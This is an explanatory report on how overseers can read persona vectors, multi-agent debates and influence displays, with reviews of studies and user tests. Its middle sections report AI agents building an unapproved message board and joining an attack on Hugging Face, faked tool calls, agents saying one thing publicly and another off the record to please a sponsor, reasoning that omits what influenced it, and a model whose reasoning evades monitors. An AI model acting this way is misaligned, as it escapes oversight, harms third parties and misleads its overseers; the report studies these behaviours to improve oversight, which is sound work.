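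Steering also activated a wider range of features that a language model had classified as related to personality. But these included "informal expressions of confusion or frustration", which one person stuck on a puzzle might also write. The experiment is good evidence that this direction affects reasoning, but much weaker evidence that several characters are doing the reasoning. According to the commentary, the conversational style and the better answers could both result from some other process inside the model.

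### How a polylogue works

A judge model reads only the text. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked at the activations as well. A polylogue is the record over time of how strongly a model's activations align with several persona vectors. The researchers used eight personas, based on a theory that divides human problem-solving into steps:

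| Persona | What it does |
|---|---|
| Interpreter | Reads and restates the problem |
| Analyst | Identifies its structure and constraints |
| Planner | Outlines an approach |
| Solver | Carries out the calculations or logical steps |
| Explorer | Tries alternative ideas |
| Verifier | Checks the results |
| Monitor | Tracks progress and notices confusion |
| Arbiter | Commits to an answer |

They made a vector for each persona from contrasting prompts, much as Karny and colleagues did for traits. At every token the model generated, they projected its activations onto each vector, as in the earlier scepticism example. The resulting values are called alignment scores, and plotting them gives a line for each persona from the start of the reasoning to the end. The dominant persona at a given token is the one with the highest score. The switching rate is the fraction of steps at which the dominant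 persona differs from the one at the previous step.

Here are invented scores for three of the personas at five points in the night-light reasoning:

| Point | Interpreter | Verifier | Arbiter | Dominant persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Interpreter |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Interpreter |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Verifier |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Verifier |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.48 | Arbiter |

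The dominant persona changes at two of the four steps between points, so the switching rate is 0.5. The last change depends on a score difference of only 0.02, which a chart of dominant personas would not show. Such a chart also shows a persona at every point, even if none of the personas describes what the model is doing, because one score is always the highest.

When Herrmann and colleagues averaged the polylogues of many responses, the interpreter led at the beginning and the arbiter at the end, with the explorer and the solver active in between. This is a plausible order for solving a problem, but the eight scores are far from independent. The average cosine between the solver's and verifier's vectors had a magnitude of about 0.75, which means that much of what raises one score also changes the other.

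The researchers measured the overlap with an effective number of directions,

r = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where each p is the share of the variation among the vectors that lies along one independent direction. Eight equal shares would give r = 8, and a single direction with all the variation would give r = 1. The four models they studied had values between 1.85 and 3.74. A chart with eight coloured lines may therefore contain only about as much information as two to four separate ones.

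### What the tests of the polylogue found

Herrmann and colleagues ran three tests on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, using three open reasoning models and one open instruction-tuned model.

In the first, they checked whether the activations matched the text. A language model labelled each paragraph with one of the eight personas, and the researchers ranked the personas by their activation scores in that paragraph. They first adjusted the scores so that no persona ranked highly just because its numbers were usually large. A paragraph earned 1 if its labelled persona came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. Ranking the personas at random would earn 0.34 on average. A tougher comparison, the frequency baseline, ignored the activations and always put the most common label first, the next most common second, and so on:

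| Model | Activations | Frequency baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | +0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | −0.24 |

The activations beat the frequency baseline in only two of the four models, and in one of those by just 0.01. One possible reason is that a single paragraph can include exploring, calculating and checking, so giving it one label understates the agreement. In Qwen, the one model without reasoning training, the explorer's direction stayed active even though the text contained almost no exploring. The model might have been considering alternatives without writing them down, or the vector might not be specific to exploring.

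The researchers then tested whether the polylogue could predict if an answer was correct. They trained a simple classifier on the persona scores from 2,660 questions, and it was right 61% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. But scores from eight random directions worked about as well. The activations therefore contain information about whether the answer is correct, but extracting it doesn't require the persona vectors.

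The persona vectors make the classifier easier to interpret. In the DeepSeek model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was a high monitor score at the very end. A cautious reading is that the model was still in a state associated with tracking its own progress. An overseer might go further and conclude that the Monitor still had doubts when the Arbiter cut the discussion short. The best predictors also differed between models, so a high monitor score may not be a warning sign in other models.

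For the third test, the researchers turned the strongest predictors into rules for steering, such as strengthening the interpreter in the opening paragraph, and tried them on 504 new questions:

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% | about +4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% | about +11 |
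| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% | about −73 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% | about +22 |

Steering helped three models, but the researchers did not test whether the gains were larger than chance would produce, and four extra correct answers out of 504 could easily be luck. Steering hurt Phi-4-reasoning too much to dismiss the result as luck. The layer or strength may have been a poor choice, since the researchers had chosen both using a different set of personas. The gains in the other models might also have nothing to do with the personas, because the researchers compared steering only with no steering, whereas Kim and colleagues also steered with random features.

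### Several voices or one process

The best evidence that conversation matters comes from training. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for correct Countdown answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. It also asked and answered more questions and contradicted itself more often, although it was not rewarded for doing so. By step 120, the judge found two personas in one of its texts, which also used the word "we".

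In a related experiment, the researchers trained one copy of the model on dialogues between personas and another on monologues that solved the same problems, then trained both with rewards. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version was right about 38% of the time and the monologue version 28%, though their accuracy later converged. With a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap grew instead, and by step 150 the dialogue version was right 40% of the time and the monologue version 18%. The conversational format therefore seems to help small models learn, at least on this puzzle.

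These results would make sense if models contain something like interacting characters. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and training for correct answers could bring several of them into one text. But the results would also make sense if the model had only learned that writing an objection after a claim leads to better answers. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text represents a discussion among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining such a discussion.

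By contrast, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueReason*, describe the same model, QwQ-32B, as reasoning in a rather scattered monologue. They joined several problems into a single prompt and measured how many the model solved. On problems from a maths competition, accuracy fell from 74.4% with one problem to 26.7% with ten. In one example, the model kept switching between questions without getting far on any. Shu and colleagues therefore trained it to reason through an explicit dialogue between agents.

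The two studies differ most clearly over the word "Wait". The judge that Kim and colleagues used could treat it as a sign of another perspective. Shu and colleagues take repeated uses of it as evidence that the model keeps losing track of its reasoning. Both descriptions can be fair, since the first study counted conversational behaviours and the second measured how well the model handled several problems at once. But the number of voices depends partly on what the observer counts, because the same habit can be classed as a debate or as an unfocused monologue.

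The polylogue shows even more clearly how an observer can introduce the voices. The theory behind its eight personas describes steps such as reading, planning and verifying, which one person can carry out alone. Calling a step "the Verifier" instead of "checking" turns an activity into a character without changing anything in the model. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* warns that even technical experts attribute human traits to technology automatically. Herrmann and colleagues recognise the problem and use "polylogue" only as shorthand for the set of scores, saying it does not imply separate agents or voices.

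*A Closer Look* offers three explanations that fit the evidence on reasoning texts. The model may have learned useful patterns of speech that resemble a conversation. It may contain representations of several reasoners that exchange ideas. Or it may develop hypotheses and strategies internally, and combining them may make the text look like a conversation. The difference matters to an overseer because "the Sceptic persuaded the Advocate" describes an event inside the model only if the second explanation is true.

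To support that explanation, researchers would need to show that the voices last. Someone should be able to identify the same voice again, which is the test *Where is the Mind?* sets for a persona. The night-light sceptic, for example, should keep its concerns and manner throughout the text and reappear when the model reasons about the lamp again. Kim and colleagues had the judge find voices in each text separately, so their results don't show that the voices last. For now, the evidence better supports the modest claim that one process reasons well when it writes conversationally.

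### How to read a chart of voices

An overseer can still use such a chart as a guide to the text. For the night-light reasoning, it might show separate bands for the advocate, the sceptic and the lawyer. The overseer can then read the passages and, if they support it, conclude that the model argued for release, noticed the missing test and changed course. Labels such as "arguing for release" and "checking the evidence" would convey the same information without suggesting that three separate advisers were involved.

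Agreement between the bands is not independent confirmation, just as it is not in a dialogue written by one call. The width of a band does not measure influence either, since a model can spend many words on an idea that it later drops. The written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer.

A polylogue chart should also show every persona's score, not just the dominant one's, so that readers can see near ties. It should draw overlapping personas as one line. A developer could score random directions with the same software and leave the chart blank wherever the personas' scores are no more distinctive than those of the random directions. Without this check, the chart will assign a persona to every word, even where the measurements don't support one.

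The overseer can use counterfactual replay to test whether a passage changed the outcome. The software cuts the reasoning off just before "Wait, the file has no overheating test", inserts a neutral sentence, and lets the model continue many times. It then does the same with the original sentence and compares how often the model decides to hold the lamp. If the rates are similar, the sentence wasn't necessary, but the missing test could still be the reason for the decision, because the model may have gone back to the file and found the gap again. The comparison works whether the sentence came from a sceptic inside the model or from a single process correcting itself.

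## Influence that the visible conversation does not show

Suppose the night-light software has a fifth agent, an Editor that shortens the advisers' messages before the Chair reads them. The developer considers the Editor a technical detail and leaves it off the display. If the Editor cuts the mention of the missing overheating test from both objections, the Chair will probably release the lamp, and it will look to the overseer as if the Chair ignored two clear warnings.

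A display that includes every agent can also mislead. Agents often change position without announcing it, and an adviser may support a plan in front of the committee but reject it in private. The Chair may also give a reason that played no part in its decision.

### An orchestrator the others cannot see

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) studied teams of five personas, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emma was a cooperative leader, Noah an independent thinker, Lily a silent observer, Derek an enforcer who respected authority, and Zoe an intellectual analyst. Each could talk to the whole team, whisper to chosen members, or write a monologue that only the researcher saw.

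The personas stayed the same in all 365 runs, but Emma's position varied:

- As a visible leader, Emma shared summaries of the discussion at three set turns, and everyone knew who had sent them.
- As a hidden orchestrator, Emma had the same three turns, but the summaries reached the others as "Team policy has been updated". Nobody told them that an orchestrator existed.
- In the peer condition, Emma was an ordinary member and nobody summarised anything.

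About half the teams also had a long list of ethical principles in their prompts. In 180 runs, an automated system in charge of a shared house made increasingly coercive demands and finally ordered the team to choose a member to send into the freezing cold. In the other 185 runs, the team reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 runs and none in the other 60.

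For the house scenario, Fukui's main measure was a "dissociation index":

D = z(share of actions that were monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words).

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the average of all runs. The last term is included because some of the house's demands were sexual. The index takes its name from psychiatry but only counts words and private turns. Among teams with the ethical principles, the index averaged 0.65 under a hidden orchestrator and −0.34 under a visible leader, a standardised difference of 0.98 (95% interval 0.48 to 1.55). Teams with a visible leader did not differ significantly from teams of peers.

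The figures for individual roles, again from teams with the ethical principles, show where the difference arose:

| Role | Share of actions that were monologue | Words spoken publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Members under a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Members under a hidden orchestrator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Peers | 6.1% | 1,336 |

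The hidden orchestrator's prompt included the sentence "Your statements are not directly visible to members," which gave it little reason to speak publicly. This explains the orchestrator's row more simply than Fukui's interpretation, that it retreated into private thought. Emma's monologues also count towards the team's index. If all five agents acted equally often, Emma alone accounts for nearly half of the extra monologue under a hidden orchestrator.

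The other half is harder to dismiss because it came from members without that instruction. But Fukui made these comparisons between roles after seeing the data, and they need to be replicated. The "protective behavior" in the title is also a word count. It averages about 28 words per agent under a hidden orchestrator, 30 under a visible leader and 31 among peers. More of these words raise the index, as a sign of dissociation, but the title describes a drop in them as a harm, so it's unclear what a high score means.

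The members gave no sign of noticing the orchestrator, which may be the most useful finding for an overseer. Fukui searched their public and private words for terms such as "hidden" and "censored" and found 16 matches among 260 member-turn pairs. None of the matches referred to the orchestrator. A keyword search can miss suspicions expressed in other words, but the result suggests that an overseer may not learn of a hidden agent from what the personas say.

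The code reviews showed no sign of it either. Every team with planted errors found at least one, and the detection rates for the three errors were 98% to 100%. Fukui concludes that checks on output can miss distortions inside a team. However, the scoring looked for keywords, and all 60 reviews of error-free specifications also contained at least one keyword, though words specific to the two technical errors were much rarer in those reviews. The reviews also involved a different task from the house scenario, so whatever happened in the house may not have happened in them. The high scores may not carry over to other models either. In three small pilots with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of teams that found an error fell from 89% to 62% and then 11%.

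The experiment did not measure whether Emma's summaries changed what the team decided. Finding out would require a trace that records every message as sent and as received, and names the agent that changed it. The software could then re-run the decision with the original wording. In the night light example, if the Chair holds back the lamp after reading the full objections but releases it after reading the Editor's versions, the overseer has found the Editor's influence. This only works for channels the developer knows about.

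### A message board that nobody had approved

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents creating their own communication channel in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

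These were working agents, not designed personas, and they chose their own names on the board, often based on their tasks. A display drawn from the intended design would have shown 1,200 separate lanes and no arrows.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. They had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private written reasoning. The copy held 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. The readable messages were sorted into types by text patterns. The largest types were information or ideas (about 37,600) and questions or requests (about 19,300).

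The investigators then matched messages to the agents that had written and read them. At first they weren't sure that a name on the board always referred to the same agent. A fuller set of transcripts let them trace almost any message to its writer, and the names proved mostly reliable, though at least one agent had accidentally posted as another. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

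To see how much was missing, they searched the transcripts for the origins of 100 random messages. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the collection contained a little over 90% of that activity.

This work revealed influence that counting messages would have understated. One agent took over the research of the board's founder and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, so an overseer who blamed the attack on the week's busiest organiser would have been largely wrong.

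The agents' private reasoning helped METR distinguish copying from independent discovery, which the night-light transcript doesn't let a reader do for the Sceptic and the Lawyer. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and another created one about five hours later. In its reasoning, the later agent described the mailbox as its own answer to an overcrowded board, so METR believes it had the idea independently. In another case, an agent inspected a mailbox seven minutes after its creation and wrote that it would adopt the convention. The two cases would look the same in a display that showed only the order of events.

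### What the investigators could not establish

METR could not be sure that the record was complete or accurate. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unapproved messages sent through the shared service, but agents also exchanged files elsewhere. At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, where the record showed one action but the agent had carried out another. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed subtler ones. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered the board itself.

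There was so much text that the investigators had to give most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These analysts wrote over a thousand pages of their own. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analysts were deceptive.

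Some questions about influence stayed open. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity on the board fell. On a timeline, this might look like a decision to give up. METR suspects that some outside process ended the runs, but doesn't know. The investigators also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could establish who wrote, read and assigned what, but could not re-run the week without a particular message to see whether the attack would still have happened. (Even with the model, a replay would have had to restore a great deal of unrecorded state.)

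Developers can prevent some of this by keeping logs where agents cannot change them and recording everything agents read from or write to shared storage, even if no one intended it as communication. Such a log would have revealed the board, but the overseer would still need a reliable way to read it.

### Public statements and off-the-record answers

An agent can keep its view from the committee without a secret channel. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents, whose roles inclined them to opposite sides, discuss a promotion, the endorsement of a bill, or the submission of a research paper. In each of five rounds, an agent gave an off-the-record answer, which it was told the other would never see, and then a public one. It also filled in a survey under each condition. Only the public answer entered the conversation.

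The researchers varied what the agents had at stake. Some prompts gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a future grant. Others strengthened the agents' existing roles, and some added nothing. No prompt told an agent to agree or to persuade. The researchers tested ten models and ran each combination five times, for a total of 750 runs.

With no added context, the public and off-the-record decisions of the agent under study differed 2.8% of the time. When added context gave it a reason to please the other agent, they differed 39.9% of the time. When the added context supported its role instead, they differed 0.5% of the time, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase. In the promotion case, one agent said off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still considered the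 evidence insufficient.

The models varied a great deal. These results come from conversations in which the agent expected to need the other's support later:

| Model | Agreed with the other agent publicly | Agreed off the record | Gave two different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
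| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |

Pressure can shift the public and off-the-record answers by similar amounts, so a small difference between them doesn't mean that it had no effect. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with the other agent in a third of cases both publicly and off the record, compared with 12.0% publicly and 10.7% off the record when nothing was at stake. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed more often off the record than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if it were hiding disagreement.

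The off-the-record answer is another output, written for a different audience, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat it as the agent's real belief. A model told that its answer is confidential may simply play a person confiding in someone. The comparison still shows that the audience changes what the agent writes, which helps an overseer decide how much weight to give an agreement.

It also exposes a weakness in influence graphs built from private belief probes. Suppose the night-light Lawyer, hoping for more work from the Advocate, tells the committee that the legal risk is acceptable but still answers "hold" when the software probes it privately. The graph has no arrow from the Advocate to the Lawyer because the probe shows no change of position. Yet the Chair reads only the public message and may release the lamp because of it. The display should therefore show each agent's public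 position next to its private one, and the probe should always use the same words to say who will see the answer.

Reading an agent's activations can also reveal a premise that nobody in the conversation has stated, without the agent having to confide in anyone. *Silent Dissent* (2026) does this with agents that give in to a unanimous majority, and finds that they still represent their original premise after yielding. An overseer with access to the model could look for "no overheating test" in the activations of a Lawyer that had publicly approved the lamp. Finding it would suggest that the Lawyer had not forgotten the problem, but would not explain why the Lawyer gave in or show that the premise still affected its behavior.

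### Reasons that a model leaves out

The night-light Chair says it followed the Lawyer's advice. Researchers test statements like this by planting a known influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) plants a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, chosen at random from those the model had not picked. It then takes only the cases where the model switches to the professor's answer and checks whether the model's written reasoning reflects the hint.

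Models often don't mention what influenced them. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which reasoning models rarely mentioned hints that had affected their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the rate of acknowledgement depends greatly on whether one checks the reasoning or the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. A display that keeps only the messages between personas would therefore lose most of these acknowledgements, unless it also kept each agent's reasoning.

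These percentages come from a keyword search, and the result depends on the method used. When *Lie to Me* classified whether models had been open about the hints in their reasoning, one method gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another 82.6%. Their results differed most for hints that invited the model to flatter the user. Models were also less open about hints involving social pressure than about hints that offered a way to break the rules. Much of the influence in a committee of personas is social, so stated reasons may be least reliable where the overseer most needs them.

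*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues against judging reasoning by whether it mentions the hint. Reasoning can mention a hint that had no effect, or leave out a hint and still describe how the model reached its answer. For instance, the Lawyer's title might make the Chair read the legal warning more carefully, and the warning might then persuade it. An explanation that mentioned only the warning would be incomplete but not false.

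Activations can supply evidence that the text lacks. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as another model that read the full reasoning. After the reasoning was complete, the probes did better. This fits the finding by Batra and colleagues that an agent's new answer is often available before the agent starts to write. But a developer who trains a probe on hints from professors can't assume that the probe will detect deference to a persona called "the Lawyer".

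Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. However, the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests in which it was told to try. METR relied on agents writing candidly about what they had seen to distinguish copied mailboxes from independently invented ones, and would otherwise have had little evidence beyond the timing.

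To test what influenced a single decision, the overseer can replay it repeatedly and change one detail in some of the runs. Suppose the software leaves out the Sceptic's message in every run and keeps the Lawyer's message unchanged, but labels its author "Intern" in half of them. If the Chair holds the lamp in 80% of the runs with "Lawyer" and 50% with "Intern", the title accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points, whatever reasons the Chair gives. But the overseer has to suspect the title before testing it, and an explanation that omits the title gives no reason to suspect it.

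## Tests of these displays with people

A good display should help an overseer suspect the right influences. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare people who use the display with people who don't.

Most published tests come from the teams that built the displays. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws the steps of a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software) as a branching diagram. This test is a useful comparison, although it involves no debate between personas.

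| Display | Participants | Comparison | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | 14, mostly students | A replay of the simulated town, with text logs | Answer questions about what agents did and why |
| VibeTrace | 20 users of coding agents | The agent's ordinary log | Answer 10 multiple-choice questions about recorded runs |
| InconLens | 5 people who build or study agents | None | Diagnose repeated failures on one task |
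| MDTRoom | 12 clinicians | The debate as one running transcript | Diagnose two patients |
| Perspectra | 18 students and researchers | A group chat with AI experts | Write two short research proposals |
| Neural Transparency | 80 adults recruited online | The same chatbot builder without the chart | Design a chatbot for emotional support |
| Multi-turn activation display | 246 adults recruited online | No chart, or a chart that never changes | Rate a chatbot's traits before and after talking to it |

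In the AgentLens, VibeTrace, MDTRoom and Perspectra studies, every participant used both versions. The two studies of activation displays assigned people to groups at random.

### Finding an error or a cause

The AgentLens study included two short tasks about why an agent had behaved as it did. In the harder one, six of the 14 participants could not find the answer with the replay and text logs. With AgentLens, which links behaviours to possible causes, the task took 72% less time on average. In a longer task, participants had to trace how a piece of news, such as the plan for a party, had spread through the town. Nearly all of them thought this was impossible with the replay, but nine did it with AgentLens.

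Tracing how news spreads is similar to tracing how one persona's point reaches a decision. But Lu and colleagues measured whether people could find a cause in the log, not whether the agent would have behaved differently without it. Participants rated the links an average of 4 out of 5 for being expected and credible, though a plausible link could earn that rating even if it was wrong.

VibeTrace produced the clearest gain in accuracy. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with the log, and averaged 44 seconds per question instead of 100. Each person answered five questions in each format, so on average they got about one more right with the diagram. The comparison is fair because Yan and colleagues showed the same ten runs in both formats, to different halves of the group.

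However, errors in a coding run are easier to display than influence in a debate. A failed command leaves an error message, and VibeTrace can colour that step red. In a separate trial with eight experienced users, one opened three red steps, then read in the summary at the end of the run that the agent had no tool for writing files. The night-light message that changed the Chair's mind would have had no red mark, and the Chair's own summary would have credited the Lawyer.

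There is less evidence on tools that help developers debug teams of agents. Kuai and colleagues cite DiLLS, the layered summary, as significantly improving developers' ability to locate and understand failures. Yan and colleagues, who built InconLens, consider DiLLS and AGDebugger effective for finding errors within one run but limited for comparing several runs. Neither remark includes how often developers correctly identified an influential agent.

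The test of InconLens had no comparison group. Five testers diagnosed the failed portfolio runs described earlier, following instructions on which view to use at each step. Each session took about 70 minutes, including an introduction and an interview. The testers reported a low workload, and one said that the same job used to take hours of comparing logs line by line. The developer who first diagnosed those runs, and who had helped shape the design, traced the fruitless web searches to sites that demanded proof of a human visitor, which the web agent couldn't provide. She confirmed this in the raw log. These results show that InconLens can lead a developer to a real cause, but not that she would have missed it without the tool.

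MDTRoom comes closest to a committee of personas, and its users felt that they could follow the debate much better. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding as follows:

| What the clinicians rated | MDTRoom | Transcript | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking how the specialists' opinions changed | 6.17 | 3.75 | below 0.001 |
| Seeing how the specialists used evidence and guidelines | 5.83 | 3.92 | 0.003 |
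| Identifying why conflicts arose and which remained | 5.58 | 3.25 | 0.004 |
| Understanding the reasoning overall | 5.33 | 4.75 | 0.250 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equivalent. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The first three differences are therefore hard to explain by chance, but the difference in overall understanding could plausibly be due to chance. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

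All these figures are self-ratings. Kuai and colleagues did not report diagnostic accuracy or test whether participants could correctly name the specialist who had changed another's opinion. The system generated each debate live, so two clinicians working on the same patient could see different conversations. Four of the 12 participants looked for influence without being asked. They worked backwards from the final consensus to see which specialists had changed their view, and in which round. One said that when a doctor suddenly changes position, "I really want to know why and what the basis was."

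### Predicting behaviour

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues first tested whether people need a display of persona scores. Participants wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot, then predicted how strongly it would bring out each trait. The researchers compared the predictions with scores computed from the model's activations. They treated the two ends of each of the eight scales as separate traits and dropped one of the resulting 16, "toxic", because no prompt activated it.

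For 11 of the other 15 traits, the average prediction differed significantly from the average score. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Their predictions still rose and fell with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had some idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait.

How wrong participants' predictions were depends on how their rating scale lines up with the scale for the model's scores. A rating of 9 out of 10 for empathy becomes 0.8 when rescaled, while a score of 0.8 means 80% of the highest value the researchers obtained from prompts written to be extreme. Nobody told participants to rate relative to that maximum. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

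These predictions came before anyone saw the chart, so they can't show whether it helped. The chart seems to have changed little on the later measures. People with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those without it, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar trait scores. Karny and colleagues suggest the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts for an emotional-support chatbot give acceptable results.

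The 2026 study of the multi-turn display measured the effect on prediction directly. Participants talked to two chatbots for ten minutes each. One was a helpful assistant, and the other was a bold character willing to play any role. Nobody had a chart in the first session. In the second, 81 people again had none, 85 had a chart computed once from the system prompt, and 80 had one that changed after every message. Before and after each conversation, they rated the chatbot on six traits. Karny and colleagues calculated each person's error as

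error = √[(1/6) × (the sum of (rating − score)² over the six traits)],

with ratings and scores both on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who is off by 0.3 on every trait has an error of 0.3. Someone who is exactly right on five traits and off by 1 on the sixth has an error of √(1/6) ≈ 0.41, because squaring gives large misses more weight.

The researchers report the difference between groups as an effect size, d. It is the average error with a chart minus the average error without one, divided by the typical spread of errors among participants. A negative d therefore means that people with a chart made smaller errors:

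| When people rated the chatbot | Scores used for comparison | d, either chart against none |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | From the system prompt | −0.49 |
| After the conversation | From the system prompt | −0.34 |
| After the conversation | At the last turn | −0.35 |
| After the conversation | Average over all turns | −0.36 |

The researchers treat the last row as the main result. If the errors in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of −0.36 means that a randomly chosen person with a chart would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The changing chart did better than the fixed one on the same measure (d = −0.32, p = 0.037), but the charts did not differ significantly in the other two comparisons made after the conversation.

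The largest effect, −0.49, is the least informative because participants could see the chart as they made those ratings. Karny and colleagues therefore regard it mainly as a check that people understood the chart. The effects measured after the conversation have a related problem. Error is the distance from the same activation scores that the chart displays, so people could reduce it by remembering the chart, even if the chart described the chatbot's behaviour badly. Karny and colleagues reply that judging a whole conversation requires combining many readings rather than copying one. This makes copying less likely but doesn't establish that the scores are accurate.

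One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, ignored the changing chart, and rated the chatbot as fully empathetic after reading its replies. The activation score for empathy was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the study counted the rating as the largest possible miss. But the researchers say the replies read as supportive on the surface. The score may have reflected a coldness that the text concealed, or the participant may have judged the behaviour correctly and the score may have been wrong. To tell which, the study would have needed independent people to rate the replies.

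Another participant, who had the fixed chart, came closer to the model's scores by disagreeing with the chart. The chart showed slight empathy, but this participant found the model "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated it −0.7. The model's score had dropped after the conversation turned to personal finance, and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. An overseer who relied on a chart made before the conversation would have missed that change.

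The charts helped mostly in conversations with the role-playing chatbot, which people also judged less accurately without a chart. This is encouraging for multi-persona systems, but each conversation involved only one chatbot, so the study did not test whether a chart helps people tell which of several personas influenced a decision.

### Confidence

An overseer should be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Average confidence doesn't measure this difference, because confidence can rise or fall equally for both.

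In the multi-turn study, people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model's behaviour, rating themselves 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046). Their ratings of the chatbot, however, were no more accurate than those of the other groups. People with a chart showed no such rise in confidence. Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts temper overconfidence.

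The conclusion is plausible but not firm. The p-value is only just below 0.05, and a significant rise in one group alongside no significant rise in another does not prove that the groups changed differently. A direct comparison of the changes would be better evidence. The question was also about a general ability to predict behaviour, and someone could answer it modestly but still be much too sure of a particular judgement.

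The other studies found no clear effect on confidence. In *Neural Transparency*, people with and without the chart were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Clinicians rated their diagnostic confidence at 5.67 with MDTRoom and 5.42 with the transcript (p = 0.531). Without knowing which diagnoses were correct, we can't say whether a larger difference would have been good or bad.

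### Trust

In *Neural Transparency*, people who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more at the end than those who did not, with an average of 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 (p = 0.042, d = 0.46). But they had also started with slightly more trust, though not significantly so, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Final trust was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of the survey answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

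The multi-turn study found the opposite pattern, with trust rising by 0.27 points among people without a chart (p = 0.014) and not increasing among people with one. These results don't justify ranking one display above the other, because more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 decisions by a committee of personas, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not:

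| | With the transcript | With a display |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions approved | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Unsound decisions approved | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All decisions approved | 72 | 90 |
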